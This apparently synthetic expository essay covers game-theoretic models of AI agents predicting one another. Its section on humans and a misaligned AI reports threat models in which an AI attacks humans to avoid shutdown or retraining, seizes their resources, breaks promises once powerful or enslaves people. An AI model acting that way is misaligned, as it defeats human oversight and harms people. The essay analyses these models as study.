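# Modelling interaction between artificial agents that do not fully model one another

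## What it means for one agent to model another

An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. People and firms are agents, but the agents here are mostly programs and AI models, such as a trading bot or an assistant that negotiates for its owner. When two agents interact, the result for each depends partly on what the other does, so each has a reason to predict the other. An agent's model of another agent is whatever it uses to make that prediction. It can be a detailed simulation or just a count of what the other did last week.

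Game theory supplies most of the vocabulary for describing how agents model one another. Its best-known tool, the Nash equilibrium, describes players whose expectations of one another are correct. Epistemic game theory, which took shape in the 1980s, studies what players would have to know or believe for equilibrium predictions to hold. Computer scientists work on the same problem because they want to build programs that can work out what another agent is trying to do by watching it.

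### A game between two programs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) defines a game as consisting of players, a set of actions for each player, and a number (the payoff, or utility) for each player under every combination of actions. A strategy is a player's plan for choosing actions. If there is only one move, a strategy is either an action or a mixed strategy, which is a set of probabilities over actions.

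Take two software agents, A and B. Each must cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. A's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose A thinks B will cooperate with probability $p$. Cooperating then earns A an average of $2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$, and defecting earns $3p$. A best response is an action that earns an agent the most, given what it expects the others to do. Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever $p$ is, so it is the best response to every expectation. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. The only one in this game is for both agents to defect, which earns them 0 each, although they would earn 2 each if both cooperated.

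The game is mixed-motive, meaning that the agents' objectives partly overlap and partly conflict (*Mixed Motive Settings*, a course unit from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this area). In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) imagine such a game between two charitable funds, each run by an AI system with 10,000 dollars to give away. Both funds value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, and each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both give to the climate, each fund counts 40,000 units, and if both clean their streets, each counts 30,000. But a fund that cleans its streets while the other gives to the climate counts 50,000, so both end up cleaning streets.

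This game is an odd way to introduce models of other agents, because in a single round A doesn't need one. A should defect whatever it believes about B, at least on the usual analysis, where A's choice has no effect on B's. A model of B starts to matter when B's behaviour can depend on A's, and the simplest way to make that possible is to repeat the game.

Suppose the agents play round after round, and a payoff one round later counts for 0.9 of a payoff now. B might be a program that always defects, or one that plays grim trigger, which cooperates until the other side defects and then defects forever. Against grim trigger, steady cooperation earns A $2/(1-0.9) = 20$, while defecting earns 3 once and nothing afterwards. Against the constant defector, A gets 0 by always defecting and −1 by cooperating in the first round and defecting from then on. If A gives grim trigger a probability of $q$,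 then playing grim trigger itself has an expected payoff of $20q - (1-q)$, and constant defection has one of $3q$. Grim trigger has the higher expected payoff when $q$ exceeds 1/18. A's choice now depends on which strategy B follows, and fairly weak evidence that B plays grim trigger is enough to make A cooperate at the start.

### What a model can be about

Suppose agent B has cooperated twenty times in a row, and both agents then receive a message that the next round is the last. The prediction of B's next move depends on which feature of B the model describes.

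A model of B's habits predicts that B will cooperate a twenty-first time, but a model of its goals may predict defection. If B cares only about its own payoffs in the table, it should defect, because it has no later cooperation to protect. If B instead adds A's payoff to its own, it should cooperate to the end, since cooperating gives it 4 rather than 2 when A cooperates, and 2 rather than 0 when A defects. B's goals alone don't determine what it will do either, since a selfish B that missed the message still believes more rounds are coming and will keep cooperating. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that another agent's utilities matter only because, together with beliefs about that agent's rationality, they help predict its actions.

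A might also know B's reasoning procedure. A planner that recalculates when it gets new information will respond to the message, but a program trained by trial and error on very long games may not respond at all. Finally, A might have B's program itself. If the code amounts to "cooperate unless the other side has defected", A can tell what B will do without any theory of B's goals.

All of these models fit the first twenty rounds equally well. Agent builders have methods for constructing each kind. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) covers methods that count how often the other agent takes each action in given conditions, reconstruct its utilities, recognise its plans, or reason recursively, treating the other agent as one that also models the modelling agent.

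### Complete mutual modelling

Much theory avoids the difficulty by assuming complete mutual modelling, meaning that each agent can correctly predict the other, including the other's predictions of it. This idea comes mainly from the knowledge assumptions of standard game theory, a thought experiment about a perfect predictor, and the fact that programs, unlike people, can read each other's code.

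Game theorists distinguish mutual knowledge from common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which the students have mutual knowledge that the instructor will be late, because each of them knows it, even if each thinks nobody else does. Once a student says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Nash equilibrium between two players does not require common knowledge, though theorists long supposed that it did.

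In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) proved that one layer of knowledge about each other is enough for Nash equilibrium between two agents. Suppose A and B each have an expectation about the other, which is a probability for each of the other's actions. If both know (assign probability 1 to) the two payoff functions, both agents' expectations, and the fact that both are rational (each maximises its payoff given its beliefs), then the two expectations form a Nash equilibrium.

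The proof for two players starts with any action that A thinks B might choose. That action must be a best response to what B expects of A, because A knows B's expectation and payoffs and knows that B is rational. The same goes for any action that B thinks A might choose. Each expectation therefore contains only best responses to the other, so together they form an equilibrium in mixed strategies. With three or more players, the result also requires common knowledge of the expectations and a common prior, meaning that the players' probabilities differ only because they have seen different information. Aumann had written in 1987 that the common-knowledge assumption underlies all of game theory, but he withdrew that claim in the 1995 paper.

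Requiring each agent to be right about what the other will choose is still a lot to ask. The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't show this, because each agent's best response is the same whatever the other does. Suppose instead that two agents must pick the same message format to exchange data. They get 2 each if both pick the first format, 1 each if both pick the second, and nothing if they differ. Now let A be certain that B will use the second format, while B is certain that A will use the first. Each plays its best response to what it believes, so A sends in the second format, B sends in the first, and both get 0, even though both are rational and know every payoff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a game with these payoffs to show that the equilibrium result fails when players can be mistaken about each other's choices. It also reports a standing complaint that the whole approach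 doesn't explain how players who choose simultaneously would come to have correct beliefs about what the others are choosing.

Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who may know the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, and so know what he expects of her. They add that they don't want to make too much of this example.

The theorem is about expectations, and an agent can know another's expectations correctly but still fail to predict its action. Suppose each agent in the format game thinks the other will pick the first format with probability 1/3. Then the first format is worth $2 \times 1/3$ and the second is worth $1 \times 2/3$. These are equal, so either choice is a best response. The expectations are in equilibrium, but the agents may still pick different formats.

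Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from philosophy, involves a much stronger predictor. *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Martin Gardner's 1974 column in *Scientific American*, includes a restatement of the puzzle by the philosopher Robert Nozick, who first published it. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices, including choices in this same situation, sets out two boxes. Box 1 holds 1,000 dollars. Box 2 holds a million dollars if the being has predicted that you will take only Box 2, and nothing if it has predicted that you will take both. You know all this, the being knows that you know it, and so on.

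One argument is that people who take only Box 2 almost certainly find the million there, so you should do the same. By simple expected value this holds as long as the being is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. The other argument is that the money is already in the box or it isn't, and in either case taking both boxes gets you 1,000 dollars more. Of the first 148 readers who wrote in, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured two. Making the predictor infallible doesn't end the dispute, at least according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, where the argument for taking both boxes stands unchanged. (Evidential decision theorists generally take one box and causal decision theorists two.)

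In Newcomb's problem, the being models the chooser almost completely, but the chooser needs to know only how accurate the being is and what rule it uses to fill the boxes. Nozick's version also covers choosers who try to make themselves unpredictable. If the being predicts that you will decide by some random event, it leaves Box 2 empty.

If agent A can read agent B's source code, it can in principle predict B almost perfectly by running that code. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that this could realistically happen with the charitable funds in their example, because donors might insist on open-source software. Programs that can read each other's code can also make agreements that other players can't, because each program's choice can depend on what the other's code contains. An equilibrium between such programs is called a program equilibrium. But if both programs try to predict each other,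 each choice may depend on the other, and it isn't obvious that there is a definite choice to predict.

### The regress

Suppose A's program begins by running B's program to find out what B will do, and B's program begins by running A's. Then A runs B, which runs A, and so on. As Conitzer and Oesterheld note, neither program ever finishes. A faster computer doesn't help, because each simulation contains another one as large as itself.

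People run into the same loop. In an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a couple lose each other in a department store. He should go wherever she will go, which is wherever she expects him to go, which depends on where she thinks he expects her to go. Continuing this reasoning never tells him which floor to search. In practice, the couple find each other because some place seems obvious to both of them, a fact about the couple that isn't in the payoffs.

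It helps to write the regress as an equation. Let $f$ be the rule that turns A's prediction of B into an action for A, and let $g$ be the same for B. If both predictions are correct, then $a = f(b)$ and $b = g(a)$, so A's action must satisfy

$$a = f(g(a)).$$

Complete mutual modelling requires this equation to have a solution and both agents to arrive at the same one. In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that play best responses have rules that output "defect" for every input, so there is only one solution. In the format game, both agents using the first format is a solution and so is both using the second, and correct reasoning about the other agent isn't enough to choose between them.

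Matching pennies is worse because no pair of definite actions solves the equation. Each player shows heads or tails, and A wins if the coins match while B wins if they differ. If A shows heads, a B that foresees this shows tails, an A that foresees that also shows tails, and B then switches to heads. There is a solution in probabilities, since John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players can randomize. Here, each player shows heads half the time. A's model of B is then as good as it can be, but it predicts B's next move no better than a coin toss would.

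So even an agent with unlimited insight into another may still be unable to predict what the other will do. Whether agents that learn from experience can reach such a solution is a separate question. One well-known condition for this is a grain of truth, which means that each agent must give the other's actual strategy a probability above zero.

### Five ways a model can be partial

Real agents usually fall short of complete mutual modelling for more ordinary reasons. It matters which reason applies, because the remedies differ.

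A may be unsure of B's type, meaning B's private goals and beliefs. For example, B may have the payoffs in the table, or it may also count A's payoff as its own. A knows how each type would behave but doesn't know which it faces. A therefore needs to assign a probability to each type and choose the action that does best on average, an approach the economist John Harsanyi worked out in the late 1960s.

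An agent may also stop reasoning too soon. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with a known end, a selfish agent defects in round ten. If it expects the other agent to do the same, it has no reason to cooperate in round nine, and so on back to round one. The full argument takes ten steps, each resting on a deeper claim about what the other agent knows. An agent that completes two steps will see a reason to defect only in the last two rounds, and a partner that assumes it has completed all ten will predict it badly. A suitable model for this case has a finite depth of reasoning and an estimate of how deeply the other agent reasons.

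Often A has too little data to tell which model of B is correct. If both agents have always cooperated, A has never seen how B responds to a defection. B's record then fits grim trigger, unconditional cooperation, and tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other side's previous move. A needs to learn a model from some of B's behaviour and test it on the rest, preferably in situations where the candidates predict different moves.

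A may be able to inspect only part of B's program. For example, it might be able to read the code that handles bargaining but not the neural network that supplies that code's inputs. A should then rely on what the visible part guarantees and treat everything else about B as uncertain.

The last case, in which A's list of possibilities leaves out the truth, is the hardest for A to notice. Suppose A considers two hypotheses, that B cooperates in 90 per cent of rounds or that B cooperates in 10 per cent, and starts with even odds. In fact B cooperates at random in 60 per cent of rounds. After 100 rounds with 60 cooperations, the odds favour the 90 per cent hypothesis by $9^{20}$ (about $10^{19}$) to 1. A is now almost certain of that hypothesis and expects 90 cooperations in the next hundred rounds, when it will get about 60. More data of the same kind will only make A surer. A needs a way to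 check whether any hypothesis on its list fits the record, and a way of acting that does tolerably well even if they are all false.

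## Describing the other agent's goals without the labels friendly and hostile

Discussions of advanced AI often describe the other agent's goals in one word, friendly or hostile. The label "friendly" goes back to the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used it in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) to describe a design target, an AI whose goals would make it reliably good for people. An AI could miss that target without being malicious. In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI could feel nothing about you and still use the atoms in your body for something else.

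Calling an indifferent AI hostile leads to wrong predictions. A hostile agent will give something up to hurt you, whereas an indifferent agent hurts you only when that is useful to it or when avoiding the harm would require it to give something up.

### From labels to payoffs

Suppose agent B's utility is its own payoff plus $w$ times agent A's payoff. An indifferent B has $w = 0$, a benevolent B has a positive $w$, and a hostile B has a negative one. In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section, mutual cooperation earns 2 each, mutual defection earns 0 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other agent gets −1. If A cooperates, B gets $2 + 2w$ from cooperating and $3 - w$ from defecting, so it cooperates only if $w$ is above 1/3. The threshold is the same if A defects. B therefore defects if it is hostile, indifferent, or only slightly benevolent, say with $w = 0.2$.

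A can't tell which of these it is facing from seeing B defect, but it might be able to tell from a different choice. Suppose B can give up 1 unit of its own payoff to destroy 5 units of A's. An indifferent B declines, but a B with $w = -1$ accepts, because it values the result at $-1 + 5 = 4$.

Game theory has exact versions of both labels. In a common-interest game, the players get the same payoff in every cell of the payoff table, so whatever helps one helps the other. In a zero-sum game, the payoffs in each cell add up to zero, so one side's gain is the other's loss. A table filled with random numbers would almost never be either kind. The Prisoner's Dilemma is also neither, and is called a mixed-motive game.

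Some learning algorithms still use only the two extremes. In Michael Littman's friend-or-foe Q-learning (2001), an agent learns from experience a value $Q(a,b)$ for each combination of its own action $a$ and the other agent's action $b$. The designer tells it beforehand whether the other agent is a friend or a foe. It then values its situation in one of two ways:

$$\text{friend: } \max_{a,b} Q(a,b) \qquad\qquad \text{foe: } \max_{\pi}\min_{b} \sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a,b)$$

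If the agent treats the other side as a friend, it assumes the friend will do whatever is best for the agent. If it treats the other side as a foe, it assumes the worst and looks for the strategy $\pi$, possibly a randomized one, that does best in that case. This is convenient because the agent only has to learn its own payoffs, but it also means that the friend is modelled as having no interests of its own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A defects under either label. It expects a foe to defect, so it defects to protect itself, and it expects a friend to cooperate while A defects and collects 3.

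### A scale instead of two labels

Ortega and Legg (2018), in *Modeling Friends and Foes*, replaced the two labels with a number, $\beta$. Their agent chooses an action $X$, its environment (which may be another agent) chooses an action $Z$, and $U(X,Z)$ is the agent's payoff. Each side has a baseline strategy $Q$, which it would play if it knew nothing about the other, and an adjusted strategy $P$. Both strategies enter one objective:

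$$J = \mathbb{E}[U(X,Z)] - \frac{1}{\alpha} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(X)\,\|\,Q(X)\big) - \frac{1}{\beta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Z)\,\|\,Q(Z)\big)$$

The $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ terms measure how far each side has moved from its baseline, and are zero if it hasn't moved. The agent chooses $P(X)$ to make $J$ as large as possible. If $\beta$ is positive the environment also makes $J$ large, which helps the agent, and if $\beta$ is negative it makes $J$ small. The size of $\beta$ sets how far the environment can move: near zero, it has to stay close to its baseline. The number $\alpha$ does the same for the agent. The environment's best response is

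$$P(z) = \frac{1}{N}\, Q(z)\, e^{\beta U(z)},$$

where $U(z)$ is the agent's average payoff when the environment plays $z$, and $N$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Ortega and Legg tried this on slot machines with two arms. In each round the machine hides a reward behind one arm, and the agent gets it by pulling that arm. The baseline is to hide the reward behind arm 1 with probability 0.4. The formula then gives these chances of a reward:

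| Machine | Agent always pulls arm 1 | Agent always pulls arm 2 | Agent flips a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly, β = 1 | 64% | 80% | 50% |
| Indifferent, β = 0 | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Adversarial, β = −1 | 20% | 36% | 50% |
| Very adversarial, β = −2 | 8% | 17% | 50% |

The machine responds to the agent's strategy as if it had seen it in advance. Being predictable therefore helps the agent against a friendly machine and badly hurts it against an adversarial one, while choosing by coin flip is safe against all four machines.

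An agent also has to know how friendly its environment is, because an agent that knows only that it is friendly can still choose wrongly. In another experiment, the machine had four arms, and the arms with higher average rewards had less variable rewards. With $\beta$ near zero, the best strategy was mostly to pull the arm with the highest average. Against adversarial machines, the agent had to mix its pulls among the arms. As the machine became friendlier, the best choice moved to arms with lower averages and more variable rewards, because a friendly machine can raise a more variable reward with less departure from its baseline.

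Ortega and Legg also let an environment choose the labels on 25 data points that an agent was trying to classify. With the classifier fixed, a slightly adversarial environment ($\beta = -0.1$) mainly caused errors near the boundary between the classes, and a more adversarial one ($\beta = -1$) flipped the labels. Once the agent could respond, it randomized its classifier a little and did much better.

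These experiments show that $\beta$ affects what an agent should do, but they take $\beta$ as given. The paper only sketches how to estimate it from past rounds. A deeper limitation is that the objective contains only the agent's payoff function, so the environment can help or hinder the agent but has no goals of its own. This may describe a rigged slot machine well, but a trading partner has its own payoffs, and might help in one situation and do harm in another without any change in its attitude.

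### Goals, beliefs and capabilities

Starting with both agents' payoffs usually works better than labelling B friendly or hostile. A draws up a payoff table in which each agent's numbers reflect its own goals. Ranking the outcomes for each agent is often enough, and if A can't decide between several tables, it can give each a probability. A then considers separately what B expects A to do and what B is able to do. Otherwise A may attribute an action to B's goals when B acted because of a belief or had no alternative.

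The stag hunt shows how much this matters. Two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Going after the stag counts as cooperating:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B thinks A will cooperate with probability $p$, B's expected payoff is $4p$ from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so B cooperates only if $p$ is at least 3/4. B cooperates at $p = 0.8$ but defects at $p = 0.7$, which leaves A with nothing if A cooperates. B looks friendly to A in the first case and hostile in the second, even though its goals are the same in both and it would most like to hunt the stag with A.

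Mistaking a wary agent for a hostile one can lead it to keep acting as if it were hostile. Suppose B defects because it is wary, but A decides that B is hostile and starts defecting too. B now has good evidence that A won't cooperate, so it keeps defecting, and each agent gets 3 when both could get 4 by cooperating. Littman's labels don't help, because the "friend" setting makes A cooperate and the "foe" setting makes it defect, and neither takes account of what B expects.

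B's capabilities can mislead A in the same way. If B lacks a tool that the joint hunt requires, it will defect whatever it wants or believes, and reassuring it won't help. If B becomes strong enough to get 3.5 from hunting the stag alone, it will cooperate even if it doesn't trust A, so A would be wrong to read that cooperation as goodwill.

### Humans and a misaligned AI

The same method applies to an AI whose goals conflict with those of humans, which is the case the labels were mainly meant for. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) model this conflict as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each side can attack the other or ignore it. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. If both sides ignore each other, each gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by attacking,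 whatever the other does, even though neither values the other's suffering.

The payoffs rest on four assumptions: a successful attacker gains resources, attacks are costly, it is better to attack than to be attacked, and mutual attacks destroy more than one-sided ones. These assumptions don't settle which game the agents are playing. Salib and Goldstein accept that it might instead be a stag hunt, or a game of chicken, in which the worst outcome for each side is that both attack. They chose the Prisoner's Dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

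Small changes in the payoffs can determine whether a law protecting AIs works for both sides. Suppose the law protects AIs from deletion, and an AI that obeys its owners keeps $t$ of the 5,000 that the humans would otherwise get. The AI will obey rather than attack if $t$ is above 1,000, and humans will prefer this to leaving the AI alone if they keep more than 3,000. Any $t$ between 1,000 and 2,000 meets both conditions. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no $t$ does, even though the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma.

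Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages. An AI could then trade, say, a vaccine for computing time. Each trade earns each side 3, so after 1,667 trades each has more than the 5,000 available from attacking. They leave out discounting and say that including it would just mean more trades, but more trades are enough only if the discounting is slight. If each trade is worth $\delta$ times the one before, even an endless series is worth only $3/(1-\delta)$, which exceeds 5,000 only when $\delta$ is above 0.9994. Parties might meet that condition if they trade many times a day, but almost certainly not if they trade once a year.

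Even if trade is worth enough, the result is a stag hunt, as Salib and Goldstein point out, and mutual attack is still an equilibrium. Let $V$ be the value of long-run trade to each side. Trading is then the better choice for a side that expects the other to trade with probability

$$p \ge \frac{1000}{V - 4000}.$$

This is one half when $V = 6{,}000$ and about 91 per cent when $V = 5{,}100$. An AI that has been given a reason to trade still needs to be convinced that humans will trade too.

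Beliefs can also cause a war that neither side's goals require. Suppose a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so an even split is better for both. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses this kind of bargaining model and argues that humans and AIs are especially likely to disagree about who would win, because AI capabilities are hard to measure. If both sides put their own chances at 70 per cent, each expects 56 per cent from fighting, and no division can give them both that much. Goldstein also expects trouble from rapid shifts in power, which make it hard to commit to a deal, and from a lack of obvious limits on fighting. An AI may have no cities or civilians, so the two sides could not agree to spare each other's.

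Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, gives the AI much more power and still finds reasons for it to hold back. The AI puts no weight on human welfare. It wants zinc to make paperclips, and humans have the zinc. If humans can credibly punish theft, the AI buys the zinc. If they can't, but can move to a rival AI's territory, it takes only some of the zinc so that they stay.

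If humans can't leave either, the AI still has to think about next year's zinc. Let $S$ be what it gets by taking everything now, $s$ what it gets in each later period once humans have lost most of their reason to produce, and $T$ what it gets in every period by taking a moderate share. With a discount factor of $\delta$, the moderate share is better if

$$\delta(S - s) \ge S - T.$$

With $S = 10$, $T = 6$ and $s = 2$, the AI holds back if $\delta$ is at least 1/2. Thompson expects an AI to be patient, since it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan.

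Thompson's last case is an AI that gets only one chance to take anything. Humans respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves little to steal, and a sufficiently patient AI then pays them in advance to produce more. In Thompson's account, the worst outcome can happen only if humans can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. Thompson notes that other outcomes can also be bad, since the same reasoning covers an AI that enslaves people and keeps them healthy so they produce more.

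### When one side is far stronger

There is a serious case for keeping the labels when one side is overwhelmingly powerful. An AI that could take everything at no risk, and would gain nothing from human cooperation, may as well be hostile for most practical purposes. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers an indifferent AI that humans can still shut down. The humans offer to let it become a superintelligence if it later spends a good part of its resources on a future they would want. The AI has every reason to agree while it is weak, but once it is strong, humans can't punish it for breaking its word, and it has better uses for the resources.

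Even if the AI could bind itself, humans would still have to distinguish an AI that had done so from one that was lying or was wrong about what it would later choose. The essay compares them to someone buying a used car for 8,000 dollars. A working car is worth 10,000 dollars to the buyer, and a broken one is worth nothing. The purchase looks worthwhile to a buyer who thinks the car has more than an 80 per cent chance of working. But if the salesman knows that this buyer can't tell a working car from a broken one, he has a strong incentive to offer a broken one. Similarly, an estimate of how trustworthy AIs are in general doesn't protect humans from an AI that knows how they made the estimate.

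Salib and Goldstein, who built the mixed-motive models, accept part of this. Goldstein says that strategic models don't apply to people stepping on anthills, and limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power. Both agree that an arbitrarily powerful AI would have no reason to cooperate. But they think that conflict brings serious losses and trade is worthwhile across a very wide range of power levels, and that AIs in this range will dominate the short and medium term.

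Thompson is more reluctant to accept the limit, but his argument depends on humans remaining useful. He appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the stronger party's time is better spent on what it does best. An AI might leave zinc to humans, for example, and work on interstellar engineering. This shows that trading with humans can be better for the AI than leaving them alone, but not that it is better than replacing them.

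Suppose that after taking everything, the AI can put its own machines on the land and get 7 per period, rather than the 2 it would get from demoralized humans. Taking everything is now worth $10 + 7\delta/(1-\delta)$, and the moderate share is worth $6/(1-\delta)$. Taking everything is better for the AI at every value of $\delta$, so patience no longer gives it a reason to take only the moderate share. Salib and Goldstein see a similar danger if the AI is most short of something humans need to live, such as energy.

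The case for the labels also has a weakness, because it assumes that the AI places essentially no value on human welfare. With even a small positive $w$, an AI with vast resources might leave humans a small share, because doing so would take so little of what it has. *If Anyone Builds It* considers a version of this objection in which training gives the AI some attachment to keeping promises. It replies that the attachment would probably take a strange form, and that flourishing humans wouldn't be the best way to satisfy it. This is a prediction about how training shapes goals, which can't be settled with payoff tables.

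The historical evidence also doesn't show which of the two views is right. Salib and Goldstein cite a review in which about twice as many studies linked trade to peace as found the opposite, while *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* points to treaties that European settlers broke once Native American tribes could no longer resist. Both kinds of evidence concern humans, who need food and land and can't copy themselves. They fit together reasonably well if trade restrains people only while they need each other.

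The labels friendly and hostile may be good enough for deciding whether to give irrevocable power to an unverified AI, but they are a poor guide to dealings between agents of similar strength, such as two companies' purchasing programs. *If Anyone Builds It* itself accepts that weaker AIs may keep deals, and that two superintelligences able to read each other's minds could hold each other to a deal.

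### Nearly aligned agents

The label "friendly" can mislead even when it is very nearly true. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two AI agents that jointly provide a service. Each picks a quality level from 0 to 7 for its part, and the service is only as good as the worse part. Humans and agents both care about the quality of the service, but each agent also gets a bonus of 4 for having the lower level, or 2 if they tie.

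If both choose 7, each gets $7 + 2 = 9$. But an agent that drops to 6 gets $6 + 4 = 10$. The other agent would then do better by dropping to 5, which earns it $5 + 4 = 9$. Whatever level one agent picks above 0, the other does best by going one lower. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, which earns them 2 each and gives humans the worst possible service.

The same thing happens with a bonus much smaller than 4 on a scale of 7 if the quality levels are closer together, and Conitzer and Oesterheld note that the alignment can come as close to perfect as one likes. The agents ruin the service through how they respond to each other. An agent that expects its partner to choose 7 will choose 6, and if both agents stop there, they still provide a good service. If each correctly predicts the other, they end up at 0. Agents that reason less carefully can get there too, since typical learning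 algorithms that look only at their own payoffs would also converge on 0.

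## Whether two agents can model each other completely

Agents that model each other completely must get their correct predictions from some source, most obviously experience. Agents that start out ignorant of each other could learn to predict each other by playing the same game many times.

### When learning leads to equilibrium

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, found a condition under which this works. Their players repeat a game forever and see every move. Each player knows its own payoffs and starts with a prior over the strategies the others might be following. It updates this prior by Bayes' rule, which shifts probability towards the strategies that best fit the moves so far, and always plays a best response to its current beliefs.

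If players' beliefs about each other's strategies contain a grain of truth, meaning that they assign a probability above zero to the strategies actually used, then with probability 1 the players' predictions of future play approach the true probabilities. For any ε above zero, play also comes to resemble an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy.

A very small grain is enough. If A's prior gives B's true strategy a probability of $w$, then the probability $\xi$ that A gives to any record of B's moves is at least $w$ times its true probability $\mu$:

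$$\xi(\text{record}) \ge w\,\mu(\text{record}).$$

Bad forecasts tend to make $\xi$ fall relative to $\mu$, but it can't fall below this limit, so A can't keep making them forever. On a logarithmic scale, A's total expected error is at most $\ln(1/w)$, which is about 6.9 if $w$ is one in a thousand. Each forecast that is wrong by ten percentage points or more adds at least 0.02 to this total, so A makes at most about 345 such forecasts on average, however long the game lasts. If $w$ is one in a million, both maximums only double.

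The condition holds in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma if each agent expects the other to play grim trigger with a deadline, a round from which it defects even if the other has always cooperated. (The deadline may be infinite.) The best response to any such belief is to cooperate until the other agent's deadline seems too close and then defect for good, which is also grim trigger with a deadline. Each agent's actual strategy is therefore among those the other considers possible. Depending on their priors, they end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever, so learning to predict each other doesn't guarantee them a good result.

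Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) that adding tit for tat to the list breaks this example. With the payoffs used earlier and a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that has fallen into mutual defection with tit for tat can cooperate alone once, giving up a payoff of 1, and restore cooperation worth 18. The best response may therefore include being the first to forgive a defection. No strategy on the list does this in that situation, since even tit for tat forgives only after the other agent cooperates.

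The theorem is also limited to play that actually happens, so an agent can stay wrong about how the other would have answered a move that was never made. It also requires an endless game. Sandroni and Werlang show in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'* that the same condition doesn't ensure approximate equilibrium play when the horizon is long but finite.

### Why a grain of truth is hard to get

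Suppose two agents play matching pennies repeatedly, with A again trying to match B's coin. Each assumes that the other shows heads with some fixed probability, and initially treats all values of that probability as equally likely. After $n$ rounds in which the other has shown $k$ heads, an agent's estimate is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. Suppose also that both agents care only about the next round, and show heads if their estimate is exactly one half.

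A then shows heads 3 times, tails 7 times, heads 11 times, and so on. B shows heads once, tails 5 times, heads 9 times, and so on. An onlooker would soon notice these runs, but the agents never do, because each can only model the other as having a fixed bias. Before round 20, B has shown heads in 10 of the 19 rounds, so A puts the chance of heads at 11/21, or 52 per cent, but B is certain to show tails, as it has since round 16.

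Each agent considers every possible bias the other could have, but the other has no fixed bias because it is adapting too. Over many rounds, each agent shows heads about half the time, which is the equilibrium frequency. An observer who looked only at these averages might conclude that the agents had learned to play the equilibrium, even though they predict each other badly.

A could expand its list to include the way B actually adapts. But this changes A's predictions and therefore its strategy, and the new strategy may not be on B's list. If B adds it, B's strategy changes too. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that the agents need a list that already contains the best responses to beliefs about that same list. Finding a large list of this kind is called the grain of truth problem.

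The list can't include every strategy, because there are uncountably many and a prior can give a positive probability to only countably many. A list of every computable strategy also fails. If A were a program that could learn to predict every program, B could be a program that computes A's next move and shows the opposite side of its coin. A would then lose every round to a strategy on its own list, which couldn't happen if it had learned to predict B and was playing a best response.

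### The impossibility results

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that the trouble goes well beyond a poor choice of prior. In many repeated games, if players best-respond to beliefs that meet a diversity condition called neutrality, each player chooses a strategy that its opponent was certain it would not play. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, restate this result and a later generalisation of it as four properties that no set of strategies can have together:

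- Each agent learns to predict the other agent's actions.
- Simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping the names of the actions, give another strategy in the set.
- For every randomized strategy in the set, there is a deterministic one that only ever takes actions to which the randomized one gives more than some fixed probability.
- Each agent always has a response in the set that is within ε of the best.

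The result applies to infinitely repeated games in which no player has a weakly dominant action (one that is never worse than any other, whatever the other side does). The payoff a player can guarantee without randomizing must also be lower than the lowest payoff to which the other side can limit it. Matching pennies meets both conditions. No single action guarantees a player better than a loss, but a player that randomizes can at least break even on average.

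The core of the argument is simplest with deterministic strategies. If A's strategy is in the set, then so is the strategy that shows the opposite side of the coin from A after every history. If B plays that strategy, A loses every round. But A is supposed to learn to predict any strategy in the set, and once it can predict B, it can win by showing the same side as B. A's strategy therefore can't be a best response to what A has learned.

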